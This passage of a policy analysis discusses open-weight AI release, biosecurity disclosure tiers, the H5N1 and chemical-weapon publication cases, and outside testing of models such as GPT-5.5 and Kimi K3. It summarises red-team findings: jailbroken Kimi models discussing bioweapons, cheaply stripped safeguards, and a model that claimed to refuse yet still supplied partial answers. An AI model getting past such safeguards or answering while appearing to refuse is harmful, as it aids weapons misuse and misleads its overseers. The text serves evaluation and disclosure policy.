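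The baseline can change while a developer is still testing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included in SecureBio's part of the gpt-oss study. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026) reported the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The gap in biology could be different.

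OpenAI's main argument for releasing gpt-oss was that the model did not reach High. Fewer developers will be able to argue this as models improve, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. A developer whose model does reach it can only argue that the release adds little to what is already available, which is the argument most vulnerable to a rising baseline.

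### The case for open release, and Evo 2

Carter and Butchello would allow fully open release only for biological AI models at the lowest of NTI's four risk levels. At the second level, a licence would let registered users share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because they think many biological tools add little to the risk and relatively few belong in the top two levels. In practice, they disagree with supporters of openness mainly about general models at the second level.

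A licence may not be enough to limit who can get the weights, because one user who ignores the terms and uploads them elsewhere makes the model available to everyone. Requiring users to register would deter casual misuse and give the developer a list of who had the model first, but it could not undo a leak.

Supporters of openness have several good arguments. Scientists need to reproduce one another's results, which is hard if a hosted model changes between experiments, as GPT-5.5's refusals did within weeks. Most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to share data and tools, and some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had to negotiate with publishers before restricting anything. A laboratory with its own computers can run an open model without paying for each query or sending confidential data to another company. Carter and Butchello accept transparency, peer review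 and further development as legitimate reasons for access to a full model.

The size of these benefits is uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for selective openness but acknowledges that few studies have measured the economic effect of advanced open-weight models. It cites an estimate that open science in general adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, but that figure is little help in estimating the benefit of any particular release. A developer can make a stronger case by naming the uses of the weights that a hosted service could not support.

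CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's staff investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on Claude models had misclassified their work as an attack. A virologist whose legitimate work a filter keeps flagging has a similar reason to want an open model, although a program for approved users might also solve the problem.

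Evo 2 is a good case for comparing these positions. In its February 2025 announcement, Arc Institute presented Evo 2 as the largest fully open AI model to date, with public weights, code and training data. Its chief technology officer, Dave Burke, compared the model to the core of an operating system, on which others can build specialised models for uses the team had not imagined. A colleague at NVIDIA said that the broad release gave scientists around the world new help in tackling disease. The announcement also gives examples of what the model can do, such as predicting with more than 90% accuracy which mutations in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1 are harmful.

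These are persuasive reasons to give many people access, but not all of them require published weights. A doctor studying a BRCA1 mutation could send the sequence to a hosted model, and Arc Institute launched a web interface for Evo 2 at the same time. Burke's reason better supports full release because developers building on a model often need to alter it, although some hosted services let users train a model further on their own data.

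The Evo 2 announcement bases its case for safety on the exclusion of dangerous pathogens from the training data. It doesn't estimate what someone could restore by retraining the model, or compare the model's hazardous abilities with those of tools that were already free. Anyone who retrains Evo 2 also builds on several months of computing on more than 2,000 specialised chips, and not having to repeat that work is a large part of what the published weights add. Scale AI and several research partners later reported that harmful knowledge may persist in open biological models such as Evo 2 despite data filtering, and that others can recover it.

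This research supports arguments both for and against publishing weights. Open weights make it easier for outsiders to look for such a weakness, but Arc Institute can't repair the copies that people already have. Carter and Butchello do not assign Evo 2 a risk level, but it resembles their example for the second level. Under that level's rules, anyone could have used the web interface, but people who wanted the weights would have had to register.

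### Testing by other open-weight developers

Only the more ambitious kind of tampering requires a million-dollar budget. In an interview published by RAND, an American research organisation, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes a 2026 study in which her team tested a few open-weight models. The team found that the safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove, and that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of leading models. She doesn't say which abilities the team compared, how close their scores were, or how much it cost to remove the safeguards.

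Her finding about cost is important context for OpenAI's study, because many people could afford to remove a model's refusals, but far fewer could afford to train it extensively in biology. A worst-case report should give results for both versions of the model, as Wallace and colleagues did, because the version with its refusals removed indicates what a fairly ordinary attacker could get.

Guerra cautions that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and that the whole process is hard to test, so researchers rely on such tests for snapshots of parts of it. She also doubts that anyone will ever make safeguards that resist tampering, so she favours other defences as well, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting misuse early.

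OpenAI hoped to guide other developers, but it has had little visible effect on them so far. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, another RAND publication, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed ways of evaluating open-weight models that account for their particular risks. They also reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family had been evaluated with all four of the approaches they checked, and most had been evaluated with none.

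To learn whether DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Xiaomi, Mistral or Meta tested a particular 2026 model for biological or chemical dangers, a reader has to check that model's own report, since a total for 37 families doesn't show this. The reader also has to check whether the developer tested an altered version or only the one it released. A developer might have run tests without publishing them.

Outside testers have examined some of these companies' models, mostly by measuring refusals. *BioTIER* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, among others. Its open-weight group includes no models from Xiaomi or Mistral, and only the older Llama 3.3 from Meta. Of the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b did best, refusing 47.1% of the requests it should have refused. GLM 5.2 refused 33.4%, and no open-weight model came near the best closed ones.

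These figures can show that an attacker often would not need to remove any safeguards, but they don't measure whether the answers were correct or useful.

Moonshot has attracted the most criticism. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) attributes "a lack of guardrails" to a group of Chinese open-weight models led by Moonshot's Kimi K3. That description is too broad for Chinese open models in general, since GLM 5.2 refused a third of BioTIER's hazardous requests. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm in July and got the models to discuss biological weapons. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work. Moonshot said it welcomed outside testing and had begun an internal review.

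## Which details are too dangerous to publish?

News that Mindgard had bypassed the safeguards on two of Moonshot's models gave Moonshot a stronger reason to fix those safeguards, but it also gave anyone who wanted help with a biological weapon a better idea of which models to try. Developers face the same trade-off when they publish their own test results. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND argue that institutions lack clear guidance on handling hazardous findings without holding back science.

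AI companies have drafted some of the guidance on reporting tests of their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a report into details to publish, share with trusted experts or keep private. The Forum, an industry body, describes the tiers as preliminary thinking across its member firms, drawn from discussions with experts. The companies therefore helped decide how much to reveal about their own products, and some of the reasons they give for secrecy are commercial.

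The tiers are cautious by default, so a developer should share a detail more widely only when highly confident that this won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. The guidance covers biology but not chemistry, although most of its reasoning would apply to both.

### Public, trusted and private

Tier 1 is public and covers the research question, the field of biology, the general design of the test, the participants, the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. The Forum thinks that these details give an attacker very little and that other scientists need them to judge a test and build on it. For example, knowing how much biology the participants had studied helps a reader decide whether the result would hold for other people.

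The Forum recommends that developers publish their methods and results in full when they use a public benchmark. For a private benchmark, it recommends printing one sample question, with anything hazardous removed, such as the name of the virus. None of the three 2025 reports graded with STREAM included a sample question. The Forum also sees little danger in publishing human scores on the same test, so developers can't easily cite information hazards as a reason to omit them.

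Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which may include government agencies, known researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. It contains:

- **Full threat models.** Experts need to discuss who might attack and how, but a complete account comes close to a plan. For the most severe threats, the Forum would keep most of it private even from this group.
- **Detailed methods.** These may include hazardous datasets or tests that a company owns. The Forum puts the detailed methods of uplift studies here, or in the private tier.
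- **Detailed interpretation of results.** Testers often use a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Explaining exactly what success on the harmless task implies could point an attacker to the dangerous one.
- **Elicitation methods.** Other testers need them to reproduce a score, but an attacker could use them to get more out of the model.

Tier 3 is for the people responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government agency. It includes specific vulnerabilities, meaning known ways to get hazardous output from a particular model. The developer can share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Training data that made the model better at a biology test also stays private, because of the risk of misuse, commercial interests and the attention it might attract. A developer may still announce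 what it excluded from training, as Arc Institute did with Evo 2. Private test sets are also in this tier, although the Forum sees some value in sharing them with trusted evaluators.

The 12-month period suits hosted models because a company can fix them in that time. A vulnerability in an open-weight model may be just as useful to an attacker after the 12 months are over.

### Why the result can change the tier

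The Forum marks eight of its 18 items as dependent on what the test finds. The tested model's name, for example, is harmless if the test finds nothing worrying, but could guide an attacker if the test finds that the model readily gives dangerous help and has poor safeguards.

The Forum's advice on naming models isn't entirely consistent. It says a report may name a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help reduce the risk, but should not name one with an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. An open-weight model with weak safeguards could fall under both rules. Withholding its name would protect people only until someone else found the vulnerability, which might not take long.

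If a developer chooses what to publish based on a test's result, that choice can also reveal the result. For example, if it normally publishes a sample question and a breakdown of scores but leaves both out of one report, readers may guess that the model did alarmingly well. The developer could reduce this problem by deciding before the test which details it will publish for each possible outcome, and by keeping the public part of the report much the same in every case.

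Experts disagree most openly about elicitation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. Without those methods, readers can't judge a low score. The objection is that a good description of how to get the best performance from a model is equally useful to someone with bad intentions.

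The Forum's compromise is to publish how much effort went into a test, such as the hours spent, and the general approach, such as whether the model could use other software. Trusted experts would get the rest. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss when it published an outline of its malicious fine-tuning but didn't release the altered models. Readers could then spot a test that took only an afternoon, but they couldn't tell whether a 200-hour test used badly chosen prompts.

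Some experts also want developers to disclose more about every part of a test when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model does lack the ability, details of how testers tried to elicit it won't help an attacker much. Outsiders also have more need to check the claim, because the developer may be using it to justify releasing the model. But when a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that a developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

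This difference is justified because the two errors have different consequences. A developer who wrongly reports that a model lacks an ability may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, or publish its weights. If the developer instead wrongly reports that the ability is present, it will probably add unnecessary safeguards, which are a nuisance but can usually be removed.

However, next year's model may pass a test that today's model fails, and any hazardous questions or prompts published with the reassuring result will still be available then. Findings of ability also need some public evidence when a developer uses them to deny people access. A virologist who can't use a model because of its "high" risk rating has a fair claim to know what the rating is based on.

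### A harmless example

Suppose sourdough bread is a dangerous substance, and a company wants to know whether its new model helps beginners make it. The company recruits 40 people who have never baked. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. Of the 20 people with the model, 14 bake a loaf that rises, compared with six of the 20 without it. The table shows how the company might divide its report.

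| Part of the report | What it would contain | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and field | Whether the model helps beginners to bake sourdough | 1 |
| General method | A controlled trial in which half the participants had only the internet | 1 |
| Participants | 40 adults with no baking experience and two hours of practice with the model | 1 |
| Model tested | Its name and version | 1, unless this would expose a serious weakness |
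| Example task | "Your [redacted] has stopped bubbling. What would you check first?" | 1 |
| Analysis | How judges decided that a loaf had risen, and how the company compared the groups | 1 |
| Main finding | 14 of 20 succeeded with the model and 6 of 20 without; medium risk | 1 |
| Limitations | Small trial; everyone had a working oven | 1 |
| Threat model | Who might want to bake in secret, and what they would do with the bread | 2 |
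| Detailed results | The model helped most with keeping the starter alive | 2 |
| Elicitation | The exact prompts and recipe-search software | 2, with hours spent and use of tools in 1 |
| Vulnerability | A way of asking that gets past the model's refusals | 3 until the company fixes it |
| Training data | Recipes that improved the model's baking | 3 |
| Private test set | 200 baking questions written by the company | 3, with possible sharing among evaluators |

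The line about the starter shows the trade-off most clearly. A would-be baker who reads only the public report learns that the model is useful, but not which obstacle it removes. However, a safety researcher outside the trusted network can't tell from it whether keeping a starter alive is the step where most beginners fail or an easy step that better internet searching would have solved. The result is much more worrying in the first case.

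A different result would change what the company published. If six people had succeeded in each group, it might claim that the model doesn't help beginners. Experts who want more openness about such claims would then ask for the prompts and software as well, and readers might discover that the company had forgotten to turn on the recipe search. If all 20 people with the model had succeeded, it might announce only that the model had crossed the company's threshold for bread.

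### The bird flu papers

The most famous attempt to publish a dangerous finding with parts removed involved H5N1, a bird flu virus. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers on versions they had produced that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans.

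US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, to review the papers. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals remove the information needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not force them to do so, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

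The board wanted to keep the details from the general public, including potential attackers, but not from scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them. It was too late to keep the idea secret. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier had already told a conference about his result and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

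The journals eventually published both papers in 2012 without redactions. At a World Health Organization meeting that February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. In March the board changed its mind after reviewing revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

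NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers no longer seemed to offer information that someone could soon misuse, and new evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

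A practical problem also influenced the decision. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction couldn't work because there was no good international system for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Both the majority and the minority called for such a system. A company that plans to use the Forum's second tier needs to set up its trusted network before it has anything to share.

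The six dissenters read the same manuscript as the majority but thought Fouchier's data could enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and focusing too much on laboratory mutations might distract from more important natural ones. The Forum's tiers leave similar judgements to each developer. If 18 advisers with access to a classified briefing could disagree this much, a company's safety team shouldn't expect the right tier to be obvious, especially in the days before a launch.

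According to Epstein, the dispute also led 39 flu researchers to agree to a 60-day pause in this kind of work, and the pause ended up lasting about a year. The US government then introduced a policy for reviewing the risks of certain research before funding it. NSABB supported this approach because an early review can change the experiment itself, not just what is published about it.

### A drug-discovery model and chemical weapons

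The main chemical case began when a Swiss government laboratory at Spiez invited a small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. In response, the company's researchers ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they used a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

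The researchers left details of the method out of the published paper but made them available to its reviewers. Ekins adds in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Spiez laboratory approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then removed more details. Publication took five months.

The paper attracted a great deal of attention. Ekins lists contacts with the White House, a call with the FBI, invitations from bodies concerned with chemical weapons, and coverage in newspapers and podcasts around the world. His co-author Filippa Lentzos told Scientific American that the research could be "a useful springboard for policy development". Ekins agrees that publication got people talking about misuse, but he asks whether the paper should have been published at all. He now recommends weighing the benefits and risks of such work, and planning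 how to communicate the results, before starting it.

Removing the method reduced the information hazard but not the attention hazard, because the headline finding was that someone could do this. Policymakers needed that finding to act, and no edit could have warned them without also giving other readers the idea. The decision to publish therefore depended on whether the warning was worth the risk of drawing attention to the idea.

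Some readers thought the warning was exaggerated. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and noted that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, takes the danger more seriously but claims only that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the model. The experiment did not show that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody had made or tested them. Publishing the missing details would not have settled whether they were toxic, and making them to find out would have been far worse than not knowing.

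A developer might publish a chemical dataset with the most dangerous molecules removed. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, found that leaving out sensitive data did not stop models from making predictions about the missing region. Adding noise to the sensitive data worked better because it made predictions there less accurate. A developer who publishes a censored dataset should therefore train a model on what remains and report how well it predicts the removed data.

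### Microsoft and the DNA-screening flaw

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. Researchers at Microsoft and partner organisations found, in computer-based tests, that AI protein-design tools could alter the sequences of harmful proteins enough to get past these checks. Publishing the finding immediately would have revealed to attackers a weakness in a defence that many companies relied on.

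Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers followed the computer security practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is available. They worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months to improve the screening software. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after the companies had widely adopted the improvements.

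The team still thought some of its data and code were too dangerous to publish. Carter and Butchello explain that someone could have used them to design sequences that evade screening, or to probe the screening for weaknesses. Microsoft consulted government agencies and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted everything published so that the work could be reproduced, and others wanted more restraint.

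Microsoft gave the withheld material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Researchers who want it must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS sorts the material by level of hazard, so a researcher who needs only a summary doesn't have to receive the software. It can release material when the risk subsides. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the service running, and the arrangement provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

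IBBIS provides the kind of system that the bird flu panel wanted 13 years earlier. Microsoft says that, as far as it knows, *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. Microsoft's account gives no figures for how many researchers have applied, how long they waited or how many IBBIS refused. The system would be much less useful than it sounds if the committee took months to answer or approved only people it already knew.

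The screening flaw was also easier to handle than most findings about AI models, because it could be repaired and the researchers could identify the companies that needed to repair it. A developer that finds a model is good at explaining laboratory techniques has no equivalent patch. It can add safeguards to a hosted model before publishing, but the underlying ability remains.

### Epoch AI's redacted database

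Epoch AI removed the entries on safeguards from the public version of the database behind its survey of biological AI models. Researchers and others with a "legitimate interest" can request them by email. Anyone can still look up a model's purpose, size, training data and release date. Epoch AI also published the totals, so readers can see how common safeguards are without seeing a list of the models that lack them.

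The likely reason is that such a list could help an attacker choose a model. The protection seems modest, because only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguards, and an attacker who picked one at random would almost certainly find one without them. A patient person could also rebuild the missing column from the scientific papers Epoch AI used.

The redaction makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, but it fully reviewed only 72 models by hand. If its language model missed a safeguard in any of the others, the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed. The affected model's developer would be the best person to spot it, but would first have to know to ask for the entry. Epoch AI could let developers see and correct their own entries without publishing the full list.

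### A study that defends its own publication

In a statement on the ethics of publishing their computer-based uplift study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the finding is itself an attention hazard, because untrained people who read it learn that a language model could make up for some of what they lack. They published it anyway, arguing that hiding it would leave governments and biosecurity specialists unaware of a quickly changing risk. They left out instructions and practical details that could help with misuse, and concentrated on combined results.

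The paper still revealed more than the Forum would recommend under its tiers. It describes how the researchers recruited participants, which models the participants could use, how much time they had and how they scored on each set of tasks. It also reports that 89.6% of the participants with language models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The Forum would normally keep the detailed methods of an uplift study within a trusted network, and might well object to publishing a finding of weak safeguards alongside the names of the models.

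The details are valuable because they show readers where to be careful, which the headline result alone does not. Ten people completed all the written tasks. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for one virology test. The 89.6% figure counts people who didn't report trouble with safeguards, possibly including some who never encountered a refusal, so it doesn't measure how often safeguards fail.

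The study also provides evidence for keeping test questions secret. A few participants found full questions from two public benchmarks online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. A developer that publishes a whole test may therefore be unable to trust the results when it reuses the test, even if none of the questions are hazardous.

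The effects of the paper's publication are hard to determine. AI companies were already strengthening their safeguards in 2026 for other reasons, and anyone the paper tempted to misuse a model would be unlikely to say so.

### Who should have to justify the decision

The strongest argument for withholding a detail is that a developer can still publish it later but cannot take it back once it is public. Microsoft's wait delayed public discussion by about two years but gave the DNA companies time to prepare. If Microsoft had published first, it could not have given them that time later. The argument is weaker for details that an attacker could find elsewhere or could not use.

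Secrecy can also hide a weak test, and this harm is easy to overlook because the people affected don't know what they are missing. Outsiders could spot GPT-Rosalind-5.5's oddly low protein-binding score because OpenAI published both the score and the format of the test. If OpenAI had written only that the model performed poorly, the result would have looked reassuring.

Secrecy can also leave defenders uninformed. Trusted networks are meant to prevent this, but someone has to choose their members. A large AI company will think of its own government, its main competitors and well-known biosecurity groups, but may overlook a hospital laboratory in Vietnam or the university teams that build most biological AI models. During the bird flu dispute, NSABB was concerned about countries where the virus was already circulating, since their health officials would need the information most.

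The board, which is outside the AI industry, started from the opposite assumption to the Forum's. It supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near term, or the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it. The Forum would restrict a detail unless the developer was highly confident that sharing it was safe. Under either rule, a developer would withhold a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards and publish the number of people in a trial. The rules would lead to different decisions on many details in between, such as which broad stage of laboratory work a model helps with most.

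The board's rule seems better for details about a test's quality, such as how graders marked the answers, what scores were possible and which result would have changed the developer's mind. Nobody has explained how an attacker would use these details, and without them the public can't tell a good test from a bad one. The Forum's caution is more appropriate for methods of getting hazardous output from a model, because they can lead to harm in few steps and can't be withdrawn once published.

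A report can withhold a detail and still disclose that it has done so. It can name the type of information, state whether the reason is safety or business, list who has received it, and give a date for reconsidering the decision. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "We have withheld the prompts for safety reasons, shared them with two evaluators and will review this in 12 months."

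## Who can check what is withheld from the public?

If a company says it has shared its prompts with two evaluators, readers still have to trust that the evaluators examined them and would have objected to a bad test. It helps if the evaluators themselves confirm this. McCaslin and colleagues included this in STREAM as third-party attestation, a public statement by an independent body that it has seen and checked details the developer withheld.

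Companies in other industries have misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. With model reports, honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than fraud, because several teams often test a model under pressure to launch it. An outsider with the full record could catch both mistakes and fraud.

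### What an attestation tells a reader

Under STREAM, a developer can leave a hazardous or proprietary detail out of its report and give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The developer must confirm in the report that it shared that specific detail, and the independent body provides a statement about it. A general remark that the company works with government partners is not enough.

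How much a reader can infer depends on what the outside body is willing to state. Suppose a developer withholds all 80 questions of a test on handling viruses. The outside body could write any of these:

- "We have received the 80 questions."
- "The questions match the description in the report, and the developer set its threshold before the test."
- "We ran the test ourselves and got a similar score."
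- "We think the questions cover the skills that matter, and that the testers drew out most of the model's ability."

Readers can tell whether a low score is reassuring only from the last statement, because the other three could all be true of a useless test. The outside body should therefore state in its attestation what it judged, as well as what it saw.

An attestation would have suited the gpt-oss review. OpenAI told METR that it had thresholds for High capability but did not reveal them. If METR had seen the thresholds, it could have told readers, without publishing them, whether the altered model came close to them.

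Thresholds also change. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 set the level of concern at 50% on the protein-binding test and 80% on the DNA-design test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the protein-binding threshold stricter, at 30%, and the DNA threshold more lenient, at 90%, based partly on a survey of 20 independent experts. Readers can see this because OpenAI published both sets of numbers. If a company keeps its thresholds secret, only an outside body that sees them at every release could report such a change.

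### SecureBio and the AEF-1 standard

At a Stanford workshop on outside evaluation, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). SecureBio writes its own biology tests and runs them on other companies' models. It also helped write AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI model evaluators. It has published an account of how it applies the standard.

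SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one that will go on sale, and for another without filters or refusal training. It reports which versions it received, and if its access was too limited to judge something important, it says so publicly.

Some companies pay SecureBio's costs, and SecureBio promises to disclose which ones do. It also promises never to accept money that depends on the results. It chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions. A developer can read the report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it can't have a finding removed for being unfavourable.

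SecureBio also withholds hazardous details. It identifies them by using its own BioTIER benchmark, consulting outside experts, or both. When it redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

Other rules protect the tests. Companies may not train their models on SecureBio's questions, and they receive only summary scores, so they can't find out which questions a model got wrong and work on those. SecureBio also keeps some questions to itself. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, the shared ones may have been in its training data.

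These are SecureBio's promises about its own conduct, and some leave room for judgement. For example, it publishes its own report only where it considers disclosure "appropriate". A reader can't tell from these promises how many assessments it has kept private, or why. A public list of all its assessments, including the unpublished ones, would show how many without revealing any results.

### Two accounts of GPT-5.5

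SecureBio and OpenAI each published an account of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5, so readers can compare the two. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions for about a week. It ran its benchmarks and had three experienced scientists question the models for a total of about 22 hours, far less than the roughly 1,000 hours that testers spent on o3. SecureBio states that it did not systematically test whether the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks.

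SecureBio measured 52.0% on its Virology Capabilities Test, and OpenAI got 53.7% when it ran a similar set of SecureBio's virology questions. Results this close suggest that OpenAI ran the test properly, but they don't show that the test measures the risk, because both organisations used SecureBio's questions.

SecureBio and OpenAI gave different impressions of whether GPT-5.5's safeguards had improved. SecureBio wrote that the model regularly steered hazardous questions towards safer answers, and that this was consistent with earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-5.4. OpenAI, summarising the same assessment, wrote that the tested versions had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model.

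OpenAI's summary also leaves out SecureBio's finding that the model sometimes said it couldn't help and then gave part of the answer anyway. On one planning task, it refused in every run and still earned marks. Anyone who only counted refusals would have recorded each of those runs as a success for the safeguards.

OpenAI did report some unflattering conclusions, including SecureBio's uncertainty about jailbreaks and its view that the model's potential to help experts plan was still a critical concern. The difference over safeguards could have an innocent cause, such as OpenAI working from an earlier draft. But outsiders can see the difference only because SecureBio published its own report.

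### More access to GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI again switched off its filters for biological content, and it also supplied a variant without trained refusals, which let SecureBio distinguish refusal from inability. One test involves getting hazardous sequences past the checks that DNA companies run on orders. The launch version refused, but the variant usually found a known way past one commercial check, so the refusal had been withholding a real ability. SecureBio judged that a malicious person would find the method inconvenient in practice.

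OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio decided how to test it. This division seems sensible, since the developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a low score. SecureBio's public summary refers readers to a full technical report for its methods and does not give the dates of access or the source of funding.

After OpenAI released the model to a limited group in June 2026, SecureBio tested its safeguards with BioTIER. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI's July summary of SecureBio's work covers the model's abilities in some detail but doesn't include the 66% refusal rate, possibly because SecureBio ran the safeguard test after its pre-release assessment.

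OpenAI described the model's ability in terms that were, if anything, stronger than SecureBio's. SecureBio's summary mentions "meaningful expert uplift", while OpenAI wrote that the model could give "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience. A company's summary of an outside assessment isn't always more favorable than the original, but readers need the original to compare them.

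### What government institutes see and publish

Governments have expertise that private evaluators may lack, because some of the relevant weapons knowledge is secret. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a version of GPT-5.5 close to the one it launched, and another with fewer refusals. CAISI and other parts of the government tested whether the models could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security.

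OpenAI reports in a single sentence that the tests did not indicate a broad increase in such abilities compared with a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse. It doesn't describe the scenarios, give the models' scores or define "broad". The result is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's tests, on which newer OpenAI models have mostly kept improving. CAISI may have tested skills that did not improve, or its tests may have been unable to detect the difference.

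Officials can also act on what they learn without publishing anything. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government what the models could do. The government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI told officials who the partners were. The public learned of the request from OpenAI.

Government institutes publish more about how to test models in general. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026 it issued shared guidance on evaluation, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. The UK's AI Security Institute reported from one of the network's discussions that how much an evaluator should reveal "remains an open question" (UK AISI).

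The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the fullest answer. It starts from as much openness as possible, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's tiers start from caution. It recommends that evaluators explain, at minimum, the test's purpose and method, the model and settings tested, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI's sentence about CAISI includes little of this, although CAISI may not be free to say more. Publishing a margin of error, at least, would not help an attacker.

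The institute's advice on hazardous material resembles the Forum's tiers, with different amounts of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can describe how it wrote and checked them, and perhaps invent harmless examples. The institute also wants evaluators to keep a large share of their questions secret, because developers could use published questions to generate similar training data.

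OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also calls for evaluators to disclose which system they tested, which tools it could use and what software ran the test. These disclosures seem largely undisputed, but it is harder to settle who may publish an unwelcome result.

### What the law requires

Until recently, companies decided what to publish. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some disclosure, and under each law some information goes only to officials.

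| Law | What developers must publish | What goes to officials | What developers may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training content; under the code, a summary of the safety report where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full safety report; technical documentation on request; serious incidents | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
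| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; for each new model, a summary of the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of risks from using models inside the company; safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Trade secrets; details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Broadly the same as in California |

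The European rules give officials more information than the public. Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign must send the EU's AI Office a detailed "Model Report" on any model that might pose a systemic risk, such as the risk of helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The public may see only a summary of this report, or none of it.

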